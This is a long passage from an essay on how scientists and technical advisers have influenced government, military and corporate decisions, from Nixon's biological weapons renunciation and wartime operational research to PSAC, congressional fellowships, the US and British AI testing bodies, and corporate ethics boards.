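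Meanwhile, Meselson had become friends with Kissinger, who worked in the building next door. They ate lunch in the same kitchen, and Meselson attended Kissinger's monthly seminar on arms control. Soon after Nixon chose Kissinger as his national security adviser, the two men met by chance at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson had been working on the subject for more than five years by then, so he had a proposal ready when what Kingdon calls a policy window opened.

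### What already favoured Nixon's decision

Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird initiated the official review. Documents in the US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that he asked Kissinger for an immediate review of the chemical and biological programmes. Kissinger then recommended a study to Nixon, who ordered one in May 1969.

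Laird had good political reasons to ask. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and many people objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, says the administration felt an urgent need to respond to growing criticism. Meselson had helped produce some of that criticism by encouraging more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012).

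The armed forces also placed little value on the weapons. Germs act slowly, their effect depends on the weather, and for most of them nobody knew what dose would infect a person. Meselson recalled that planners therefore couldn't work out how many aircraft to send, and that Fort Detrick had great trouble finding a service that wanted its products. He also doubted that any biological weapon had ever become standard equipment. That was somewhat overstated, since the Army held stocks of several agents that it had to destroy after Nixon's decision. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of using biological weapons, but Laird supported giving them up. The United States could also threaten to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

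Kissinger chaired the main meeting of the review group on 30 October. The National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) lists officials from the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs, the CIA, the arms control agency and the White House science office. Meselson was not among them. On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological programme, destroy its stocks and limit research to defence.

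In an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Meselson said that Nixon "had little hesitation" once the matter was before him. This supports the view that the decision suited Nixon and that the hard part was bringing it to him, for which Laird's request was at least as important as Meselson's friendship with Kissinger. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, so we have no considered account of their motives from them.

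A comparison with chemical weapons shows how much military interests mattered. Meselson opposed those too and had the same access in 1969, but he achieved much less, because the armed forces wanted these weapons. That September he circulated a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using gas and germs in war. Nixon agreed to ask the Senate to approve the protocol, and he renounced the first use of lethal chemical weapons. But he kept the stockpile, and his administration maintained that the protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

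### The decision on toxins

Nixon's announcement left open whether the Army could keep toxins, which are poisons produced by bacteria, snakes and other living things, though chemists can make some of them. Nixon had already renounced toxins if they counted as biological weapons, but the Army could keep them if they counted as chemical weapons. By Meselson's account, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all toxins, Laird wanted to keep those that chemists could make, and the State Department wanted to give up all of them. Kissinger's paper for the president recommended Laird's compromise. Meselson guessed that Kissinger needed Laird's help on other matters.

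In January 1970 Meselson circulated a paper titled *What Policy for Toxins?* Most of it was technical, but he added a section on the president's authority and credibility, using a line from a *Washington Post* editorial that had asked how a president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". The paper appears with the official memoranda in the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*.

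Nixon made the decision one evening in February at Key Biscayne, Florida. Kissinger couldn't find Meselson's paper and tried to telephone him, but Meselson was out to dinner. Late that night Kissinger told Doty that he had found the paper and that Nixon had renounced all toxins. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the paper's section on credibility had mattered to Nixon.

The case for Meselson's influence is stronger here than in November, because Nixon rejected his main adviser's recommendation. But the story depends on Meselson's memory, more than fifty years later, of what Kissinger had told him, and in the same interview he mistakenly credited Ronald Reagan with proposing the ABM Treaty. A copy of the paper with Nixon's own notes would be much better evidence than the known copy, which has notes by Kissinger's assistant. The State Department had already recommended the option Nixon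 chose, and he could have read the editorial himself. Toxins also had so little military value that Nixon lost almost nothing by giving them up.

### The secret Soviet programme

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1969, and Nixon's decision allowed the United States to support it. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It banned the development and possession of the weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed, then greatly expanded its own programme in secret, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

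Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Meselson considered their explanation plausible for much of the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led the investigation that disproved it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed that the Americans had ended their biological weapons program. Andrei Sakharov had said much the same about how Stalin would have seen American restraint over the hydrogen bomb.

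The Soviet programme was a serious failure of the treaty, but it doesn't show that Nixon made a mistake. The United States gave up weapons that its forces barely wanted, and there is little reason to think keeping them would have stopped the Soviets. The programme does count against the hope that American restraint would keep other powers from pursuing a cheap strategic weapon. Meselson has repeated a former Soviet negotiator's argument that even a treaty without inspections can help, because when a committee considers starting a secret programme, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other countries find out. If anyone in Moscow asked this in the early 1970s, it did not stop the programme.

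Diplomats later tried to add inspections. According to Meselson, the American drug industry's trade association opposed visits to factories because it assumed they would be bad for its members. The head of Merck, one of the largest drug companies, told him over lunch that he would have welcomed the visits and that the association had never asked. By then the United States had left the talks.

### Soviet scientists and nuclear testing

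In 1983 President Reagan proposed a missile defence based partly in space. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, responded by founding the Committee of Soviet Scientists. According to Physics Today, he wanted to teach arms control to a new generation of Soviet scientists, himself included, and to have Soviet scientists try to persuade Washington of what American scientists had told Moscow in the 1960s. The committee also advised its own government not to copy Reagan's system, because cheaper countermeasures could defeat it.

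Contacts with Americans had some effect on Soviet policy even before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In August 1983 the Soviet government stopped testing anti-satellite weapons and proposed a treaty that borrowed a good deal from a draft by two American physicists, Garwin and Kurt Gottfried. Borrowed text is better evidence of influence than a shared opinion, because separate drafters are unlikely to write the same clauses by chance. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov* (1997), Velikhov took some of the credit for the halt in testing, which he had discussed with Sergei Akhromeev, one of the country's most senior officers.

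Velikhov got to know Gorbachev on an official trip to Britain in December 1984, three months before Gorbachev became Soviet leader, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials replied that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and might be cheating. *Time* called the halt "rather self-serving".

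That October Velikhov suggested to Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, that outsiders could check whether the Soviet Union had really stopped testing. Von Hippel describes finding three possible partners in *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019). An international group of parliamentarians couldn't take part unless the United States joined the halt, and the Reagan administration would not allow the US Geological Survey to help. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which quickly raised $1 million. By July 1986 American seismologists were recording earthquakes but no explosions near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

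Velikhov later told von Hippel that Gorbachev had taken the project to the Politburo, the party's highest body, where hardliners strongly opposed letting foreigners in. Afterwards Gorbachev suggested dropping it, and Velikhov answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." If this is accurate, Velikhov's influence is unusually clear, because Gorbachev had just said what he would otherwise have done. But the story comes from Velikhov, and it flatters him. Von Hippel and colleagues also write that Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend in May before signing the agreement. Both accounts could be true if the approval came from lower officials, and the Politburo's records would be the best way to check.

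Besides his advice, Velikhov's success also depended on his authority to sign an agreement with a foreign organisation on behalf of the Academy, which he used before the Politburo had considered the question. This fits Burja and Lerangis's claim about the need to be the decision-maker better than it fits the usual picture of a persuasive scientist.

Sceptics give the scientists little credit, and many of them think Reagan's military spending forced Gorbachev to retreat. Even von Hippel (2013) writes that Gorbachev and his liberal advisers wanted to end the arms race, so American scientists probably didn't give him that aim, but they did give him a way to pursue it. A shortage of money might explain why a government would stop testing, but not why it would let foreigners put seismometers near its test site. Gorbachev allowed tests to resume in February 1987 after the United States had refused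 to join the moratorium, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium* reported the sixteenth that September.

The monitoring had more effect in Congress, where opponents of a test ban had long argued that nobody could verify one. In August 1986 the House voted to stop all but the smallest American tests as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the seismologists can claim only part of the credit for the halt or the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has never entered into force, though von Hippel and colleagues write that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

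Gorbachev's change of position on missile cuts suits the counterfactual test because his earlier position is on record. In October 1986 he refused to agree to deep cuts unless Reagan limited missile defence. In February 1987 Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, told an international forum in Moscow that the Soviet Union should drop this condition because Reagan's system would fail anyway. Two weeks later Gorbachev offered a separate treaty on medium-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed it in December.

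A few days before the forum, Sakharov rehearsed these arguments with von Hippel and another American in his flat. The KGB had bugged the flat and sent Gorbachev a transcript, and Evangelista later obtained it. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined passages, mostly facts about the balance of forces. He seems to have read the conversation for information, but the underlining doesn't show that it changed his mind, and other people had been giving him the same advice in private. Politburo notes could show whether he already planned to drop the condition before February, and whose arguments he used to defend the change.

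### Asilomar: scientists who wrote the first rules

Biologists in the 1970s had an easier task, because they could restrict a technology without persuading a head of government. Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues worried that recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genes from different organisms, might accidentally produce dangerous bacteria. In 1974 they published a letter asking other scientists to pause some of the experiments, and most complied. By contrast, when Szilard asked physicists in 1939 to stop publishing on fission, they refused at first.

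In February 1975 Berg's group held a meeting at Asilomar in California, where the participants, nearly all life scientists, proposed rules for assessing risks and containing experiments. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology, these rules became the core of the guidelines that the National Institutes of Health issued in June 1976 for the research it funded.

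The experts at Asilomar were also the scientists doing the experiments, and no general or minister was demanding that they continue. Writing the rules themselves also suited them, since Congress might have imposed stricter ones. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, although the new techniques could obviously help make them and the Soviet Union was secretly starting to use genetic engineering for that purpose.

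The biologists soon lost control of the rules. On the evening the federal guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on the research. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it couldn't agree on rules the city council would accept. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that went beyond the federal requirements, after residents had called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. *Issues in Science and Technology* concludes that the biologists' self-policing was only a small part of a much larger process. That fairly describes Cambridge, although the scientists had written the rules the city started from.

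## Experts placed inside governments and armed forces

The biologists who met at Asilomar could write rules for genetic research because they ran the laboratories. Experts who don't control a technology can gain some of that influence by joining the organisation that does. An adviser on the staff sees the figures every day, knows when officials will settle a question, and can help carry out the decision. Colleagues also come to trust someone who has been useful before. But the organisation controls the adviser's pay, information and prospects, and expects the adviser to keep disagreements private. Advisers inside technology companies accept much the same terms, but governments and armed forces have a longer record of employing advisers.

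### Counting shells and submarines

In 1940 Patrick Blackett, the physicist who later criticised Lindemann's bombing estimate, joined the headquarters that commanded Britain's anti-aircraft guns. His small group, which included physiologists, an astrophysicist and a surveyor, studied how to get better results from equipment the Army already had. This kind of work became known as operational research.

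Gun crews on the coast seemed to need only half as many shells to bring down an aircraft as crews inland. After trying several explanations, the scientists found that the coastal crews were claiming too many aircraft. The Army checked inland claims against the wreckage, but nobody could do that over the sea. An outside adviser who saw only the totals might have told every battery to copy the coastal ones.

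Blackett wrote in a 1941 memorandum, *Scientists at the Operational Level*, that scientists should work at headquarters with full access to reports from the fighting, and should advise the commander without giving orders. That year he moved to Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted German submarines, where the Welsh physicist E. J. Williams joined him.

Coastal Command's crews set their depth charges to explode at 100 feet because planners assumed that a submarine would usually spot the aircraft about two minutes before the attack, which gave it time to dive roughly that deep. Williams saw that this average was a poor guide to the best setting. A submarine moving underwater at 6 knots covers about 10 feet a second. Ten seconds after diving, it is within about 100 feet of where it disappeared, but after 50 seconds it could be 500 feet away, so the area in which it might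 be is 25 times as large. A charge had to explode within about 20 feet of the hull to sink it. Pilots therefore had little hope of hitting a submarine that had dived early, and their charges exploded too deep to sink the ones they could still see.

To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose that in 100 attacks, 60 submarines are already deep and 40 are near the surface. If the charges explode at the right depth, they sink 1 in 50 of the deep submarines and 1 in 10 of the shallow ones.

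Set for 100 feet: 60 × 1/50 = 1.2 sunk

Set for 25 feet: 40 × 1/10 = 4 sunk

The shallow setting more than triples the number of sinkings, even though most of the submarines are deep.

Coastal Command soon set its depth charges to explode at a shallower depth, but had to wait until 1942 for a fuse that worked at 25 feet. According to often-quoted figures, attacks on submerged submarines sank 1 per cent of them before the change and 7 per cent afterwards. Blackett thought few tactical changes so small had ever gained so much. He also recalled that captured German crews believed the British had a more powerful explosive.

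They were right about the explosive. That same year, Coastal Command began using depth charges filled with Torpex, which was about 50 per cent more powerful than TNT. In the quoted figures, the share of submarines damaged but not sunk fell from 14 to 11 per cent, so the share of attacks that did any harm rose only from 15 to 18 per cent. At least half of the gain therefore came from sinking submarines that would otherwise only have been damaged, which could result from either a better depth or a better explosive. Williams's reasoning is sound, but these figures can't show how much of the sevenfold rise was due to him.

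### How large should a convoy be?

Blackett's group at the Admiralty later studied the size of merchant convoys. The naval staff preferred about 40 ships and did not normally allow more than 60. In the records for 1941 and 1942, convoys averaging 32 ships lost 2.5 per cent of them, while those averaging 54 lost 1.1 per cent. The smaller convoys therefore lost about 0.8 of a ship each (32 × 0.025) and the larger ones about 0.6 (54 × 0.011), so a larger convoy did not lose more ships.

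This could have been a coincidence, since the larger convoys might have sailed in safer months. The scientists looked for a mechanism by dividing the danger into three parts: the chance that submarines find the convoy, the chance that one gets past the escorts, and the number of ships it then sinks. A convoy of 80 ships is hardly easier to find in an ocean than a convoy of 40. A submarine that gets past the escorts has a limited number of torpedoes, so it sinks about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one.

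An attacker's chance of getting past the escorts depends on how far apart the escorts are, and the line they guard grows more slowly than the number of ships in the convoy. Suppose 40 ships fill a circle with a radius of 1.5 miles, and the escorts patrol 3 miles outside it. Their ring is 2π × 4.5, or about 28 miles long. With 80 ships at the same spacing, the convoy's radius grows by a factor of √2 to about 2.1 miles, and the ring is about 32 miles long, an increase of only 14 per cent.

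If 160 ships cross in four convoys and each convoy loses one ship, the total loss is four ships. If they cross in two convoys, the loss should be about two ships, and probably fewer, because each convoy can have twice as many escorts.

The Admiralty accepted the argument for larger convoys in the spring of 1943. That May the German navy withdrew most of its submarines from the North Atlantic after heavy losses, due mostly to long-range aircraft, radar, codebreaking and stronger escort groups. The largest convoys therefore sailed after most of the danger had passed. They freed escorts for other work, but any estimate of how many ships they saved is a guess. Blackett regretted that his group had not studied the question a year earlier.

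The historian William Thomas argues in *Rational Action* (2015) that operational research mostly extended officers' own ways of thinking. He disputes the impression Blackett's writings can give, that scientists brought reason to officers who had been relying on instinct. The submarine work fits Thomas's argument, since officers had kept the records, had already reasoned about the depth of a diving submarine, and were willing to change the setting.

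Bomber Command also had an operational research section, but the results were much worse. The physicist Freeman Dyson joined it in 1943, aged 19. In *Disturbing the Universe* (1979) and later essays, he recalled that the section found no sign that experienced crews were more likely to survive a mission, although the command told crews they were. A colleague found that far fewer men escaped from a stricken Lancaster than from other bombers, and spent about two years trying to get its narrow escape hatch enlarged. By Dyson's account, the head of the section avoided telling the commander, Arthur Harris, anything he did not want to hear.

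Dyson wrote long afterwards and with obvious guilt, so he may have been unfair to his superiors. If Dyson's account is right, the section had the data and was close to the commander, but its findings embarrassed him. Williams, by contrast, could offer Coastal Command a way to sink more submarines, which everyone there wanted.

### Scientists in the White House

President Truman created a science advisory committee in 1951, but *Public advocates, private advisors* notes that he put it in the Office of Defense Mobilization, not the White House. It had little influence until October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Eisenhower met the committee within two weeks. He then moved it into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and made James Killian, the president of MIT, his full-time science adviser. He later told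 Killian that the scientists were one of the few groups in Washington that seemed to be there to help the country rather than themselves.

Until then Eisenhower had heard about nuclear testing mainly from people who wanted it to continue. In June 1957 Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, brought Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller to tell him that more tests would lead to bombs with very little fallout. Killian's committee advised him in the spring of 1958 that a halt would benefit the United States, which was ahead in weapons design. That summer Western experts, led by James Fisk of PSAC, met Soviet experts in Geneva, and the two sides agreed that a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect explosions as small as 5 kilotons. The day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests and negotiate a ban.

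PSAC probably influenced that offer, because it ended the near monopoly that supporters of testing had held on technical advice to the president. But the Soviet Union had announced a halt to its own tests in March, and fallout was alarming people in many countries. Eisenhower already had political reasons to want a ban, and the scientists told him he could verify one.

American underground tests that autumn produced weaker seismic signals than the experts had assumed, and the detection network now seemed reliable only above about 20 kilotons. Opponents of a ban used the correction to strengthen their case. In 1963 President Kennedy signed a treaty that prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where they were hardest to detect.

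The historian Zuoyue Wang argues in *In Sputnik's Shadow* (2008) that the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) was especially valuable when it told presidents what technology could not do. Presidents who have already promised a technology do not welcome such advice. In 1969 PSAC member Richard Garwin led a review of the supersonic transport, a passenger aircraft that Boeing was developing with government money. His panel recommended ending the funding, but the White House kept the report secret and President Nixon continued the project.

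Garwin testified against the aircraft in Congress the following year. He relied on public information and did not disclose his panel's report, but Congress knew that he advised the president. He warned that the aircraft would make as much noise on take-off as 50 jumbo jets. In March 1971 the House voted against further funding, the Senate did the same by 51 to 46, and the project ended. A lawsuit forced the release of the report that August.

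The vote was so narrow that a prominent expert witness may well have mattered, though environmental groups and senators worried about the cost had been fighting the aircraft for years. Garwin almost certainly had more influence in public than in private, since the secret report had not changed Nixon's mind. The White House saw his testimony as disloyal, and it had a point, because a president who expects his advisers to testify against him will tell them less. But if the advisers had all kept quiet, Congress would have voted without hearing from some of the people who knew most about the aircraft.

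In January 1973 Nixon announced that he was abolishing the White House science office, and PSAC ended with it. The head of the National Science Foundation became science adviser but worked outside the White House. Garwin's testimony is often given as the reason, but former presidential science advisers had also publicly opposed Nixon's missile defence, many academic scientists opposed the Vietnam War, and Nixon was cutting his staff overall. We can't tell which was decisive. PSAC was easy to abolish because it existed only as long as the president wanted it.

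Congress re-established a White House science office by law in 1976, and George H.W. Bush created the present council, PCAST, in 1990. *Public advocates, private advisors* uses the term "contested autonomy" for the remaining difficulty, which is that a council must be useful to the president who appoints it and still look independent to the public. One response is to debate in private. Bush's council held 11 closed meetings in three years, and all 46 meetings scheduled under Obama had a closed portion. Privacy lets members be frank with the president, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know when he has ignored their advice.

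### McNamara's analysts and the defence budget

PSAC's members served part-time and did not help write budgets. The analysts Robert McNamara brought to the Pentagon in 1961 worked there full-time and gained much more power over decisions about weapons.

Each armed service had planned its forces largely on its own, within a fairly stable share of the defence budget. Charles Hitch, an economist from RAND, introduced a system that grouped weapons by purpose and projected their costs over several years. Officials now had to compare the Navy's missile submarines with the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles. Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, ran the office of systems analysis, which made the comparisons.

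In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith estimated the damage that a given number of one-megaton warheads would do if they reached Soviet targets.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 59% |
| 200 | 52 | 72% |
| 400 | 74 | 76% |
| 800 | 96 | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 | 77% |

Doubling the force from 400 to 800 warheads would have destroyed only one more percentage point of Soviet industry. This was a strong argument against buying missiles without limit, but it couldn't determine how many were enough. Someone had to judge how much destruction would deter a Soviet leader, and economists had no special knowledge of that. McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, fewer than the Air Force wanted and more than Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought necessary. He chose that number partly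 because he had to satisfy Congress.

The analysts' power came from drafting. Every year they wrote the memoranda in which McNamara proposed the size of each force to the president and gave his reasons. The services and the Joint Chiefs could object, but they had to respond to the analysts' draft by the analysts' deadline, with figures that the analysts would check. McNamara then based the budget on the result. Enthoven could not order generals to give up aircraft, but their requests for more had to pass his office's review.

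Many officers resented McNamara's civilian analysts. Thomas White, a former head of the Air Force, complained in 1963 about "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls" defence intellectuals. Enthoven, one of the analysts, is supposed to have told a general, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." This was a fair answer about nuclear strategy but not about most other kinds of fighting. In 1962 the House Armed Services Committee threatened to order the administration to spend money on the B-70, a bomber McNamara wanted to cut back, and gave way only after Kennedy spoke to the committee's chairman. The services also hired their own analysts, which may have been the more effective response.

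The office had much less influence on the conduct of the Vietnam War, which was not a budget decision. In 1967 it began circulating reports on the fighting, which indicated that the enemy started most engagements and so could largely control its own losses. This meant that the American strategy of wearing the enemy down was unlikely to work. The Joint Chiefs tried to restrict the reports' circulation, and the strategy continued. The analysts used much the same methods as before, but nobody had to respond to their reports before acting.

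Two later changes help to separate the effect of the analysts' skill from that of their position. Melvin Laird, who became secretary of defence in 1969, let the services propose their own forces within spending limits and had the analysts review the proposals. The office survived but lost much of its power. President Johnson had ordered civilian agencies to adopt the budgeting system in 1965, but few of their heads used it as McNamara had, and the Nixon administration dropped the requirement in 1971. To have influence, the analysts apparently needed both a procedure that put their draft first and a decision-maker who relied on it.

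### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

Congress has far fewer experts than the Pentagon. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and its members' offices have little money to hire scientists. Fellowships fill part of the gap by lending experts to these offices, usually for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed its first congressional fellows in 1973, the year Nixon abolished the White House science office. It later expanded the programme to federal agencies. TechCongress, founded in 2015, runs a similar programme for technologists.

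A congressional fellow can help draft a bill, prepare questions for a hearing and warn a member of Congress that a proposal is technically impossible. Some fellows stay in government, and a few become decision-makers. The physicist Rush Holt was a congressional fellow in the early 1980s and later served eight terms in the House of Representatives.

Evaluations of these programmes, which rely mostly on surveys and career histories, show that fellows and their supervisors generally value the experience and that many fellows remain in policy work. This is good evidence that the programmes train people, but not that Congress makes different decisions as a result. Offices that ask for a science fellow are probably already more interested in science than those that don't. A programme with more requests than fellows could assign fellows by lottery and compare the later bills of offices that did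 and didn't receive one, much as Crowley and colleagues did when they put randomly chosen congressional offices in touch with researchers.

The funding of advisers has caused a dispute in AI policy. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed largely by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Critics said the fellows would draw attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that rules such as licences for advanced models might protect leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

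Horizon replied that it did not promote particular policies, and that its funders did not choose the fellows or decide where they worked. Host offices select and supervise fellows, so a senator can ignore or dismiss one. These are reasonable safeguards against a funder giving instructions, but they do less to stop it from influencing who becomes a fellow. A funder concerned about one type of risk can pay for a programme likely to attract people who share that concern. The same objection applies to companies. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology firms had helped to fund a group of AI fellows through AAAS.

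The critics showed that the fellows had access, but offered much less evidence that the fellows had influence. Congress has not enacted the licensing system the critics feared. Many people with no connection to Horizon, including the heads of several AI companies, were also worried about advanced AI in 2023, so nobody can credit a senator's interest in the subject to a fellow without knowing what the senator thought before the fellow arrived. The dispute would matter much less if Congress itself paid for enough technical staff.

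### The US and British AI testing bodies

Governments have also created expert bodies to test AI models. The American one, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Biden's administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, which presumably led to the latest name.

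The centre tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it can't require companies to take part. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced voluntary arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that include tests before release. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also makes the centre industry's main contact in the government and gives it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. Its staff therefore test American models for an administration that also wants to promote them abroad.

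The administration hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in early November.

In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, then cited two anonymous former government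 officials who said that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Cairncross has since left, so if the plan still stands, his acting replacement, Jay Clayton, may take his place as a supervisor.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since PSAC gained influence by moving into the White House, but the White House kept Garwin's report secret.

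Publication is a better test of the centre's independence than its place in the hierarchy. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the centre had been told to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The Associated Press wrote more broadly that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST lists several later items, including an assessment of GLM-5.2 (a Chinese model released on 16 June), an item on its successor, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. Perhaps the restriction applies mainly to American models. There could be a good security reason to withhold details of a dangerous capability, but outsiders can't tell whether that explains the restriction. The Information reports that the White House cyber office withheld key papers on the voluntary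 testing scheme despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them.

Britain's AI Security Institute is also inside the government, as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It answers to ministers and needs companies' cooperation to get early access to models. It differs from the American centre mainly in resources and openness. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. The British institute has also continued to publish findings about leading models, including a broad survey of trends in December 2025. A minister could still stop it from publishing, since its independence depends on government policy.

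In 2019, Jade Leung predicted that researchers would lose political influence. She later became the British institute's chief technology officer and, in 2025, also the prime minister's AI adviser. Her career is consistent with the prediction, because she gained her access by joining the state.

The best evidence that either body has an effect comes from changes to companies' products. In 2025 the American centre found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI might have found the flaws later by itself, but the testing got them fixed sooner. There is no comparable public record of a president or prime minister changing a decision about AI because of a test result.

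## Safety and ethics advisers inside technology companies

Government testing bodies can usually see a new AI model before release only if its developer lets them. The developer's own staff can see it during training, when it is easiest to change. Companies also invite some outsiders to advise them. Internal and outside advisers work under four main arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the adviser sees | Whom the adviser can tell | Power to stop a project |
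|---|---|---|---|
| Outside advisory board | What executives choose to show it | Executives, and the public if members publish or resign | Usually none |
| Social scientist in a laboratory | Daily experiments and conversations | The researchers, and other scholars in print | None |
| Permanent safety or ethics staff | Products, plans and test results, within limits | Managers; telling outsiders may cost them their jobs | None, unless a release needs their approval |
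| Evaluator from an outside body | What the agreement with the company allows | The company, and often the public | None, unless a law or contract grants it |

### Google's council and Axon's board

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its members included the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. The council was due to meet four times that year and had no authority over products.

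Many Google employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigration. More than 2,000 of them signed a petition for her removal, and another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met, so nobody can tell whether Google would have taken its advice. The staff protest decided the matter because Google needed its engineers much more than it needed eight outside advisers.

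In 2019 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, advised against putting face recognition on the cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

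The board's vote did not stop the chief executive. The resignations may have, but the plan had already attracted a lot of public criticism, and he announced the pause at about the time the members left. Commercial interest explains the two outcomes better than the quality of the advice does. In 2019 Axon lost little by giving up a feature that did not yet work well. Board members can also put pressure on a company by resigning only once.

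### Social scientists at the laboratory bench

Erik Fisher, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University, studied whether an adviser could influence research by asking researchers questions as they worked. *Ethnographic Invention* (2007) describes where he began, in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado. Whenever an engineer faced a choice, Fisher and the engineer discussed the decision, the considerations affecting it, the alternatives and the possible results of each. An engineer growing carbon nanotubes, for example, has to pick a catalyst and may simply use the one earlier researchers used. By Fisher's account, the conversations contributed to the choice of a different catalyst and to safer laboratory practices.

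Fisher then organised a larger programme, Socio-Technical Integration Research, with money from the US National Science Foundation. Ten doctoral students worked in 20 laboratories in ten countries. Each student typically compared two laboratories and spent about 12 weeks in each. They recorded changes in experimental design, the handling of hazardous materials and the way scientists explained their work to the public. Daan Schuurbiers, who used the method in a Dutch and an American biotechnology laboratory, found that scientists would readily reconsider how they carried out their research but were less willing to reconsider the assumptions behind it.

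These changes are small, but the evidence that the adviser contributed to them is stronger than for most boards. The social scientist was present before the decision and could record what the researcher intended and what changed after a particular question. The main weakness is that the studies had no comparable laboratories without a visitor, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The laboratories had also agreed to take part, and the people recording the changes had some interest in finding them.

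The method suits a scientist who can change an experiment the same day. It would probably have much less effect on an engineer who needs approval from several managers to change a product, or on an executive who has already promised the product to customers. Most of the sites were university laboratories, so the studies are weak evidence of how well the method works in companies.

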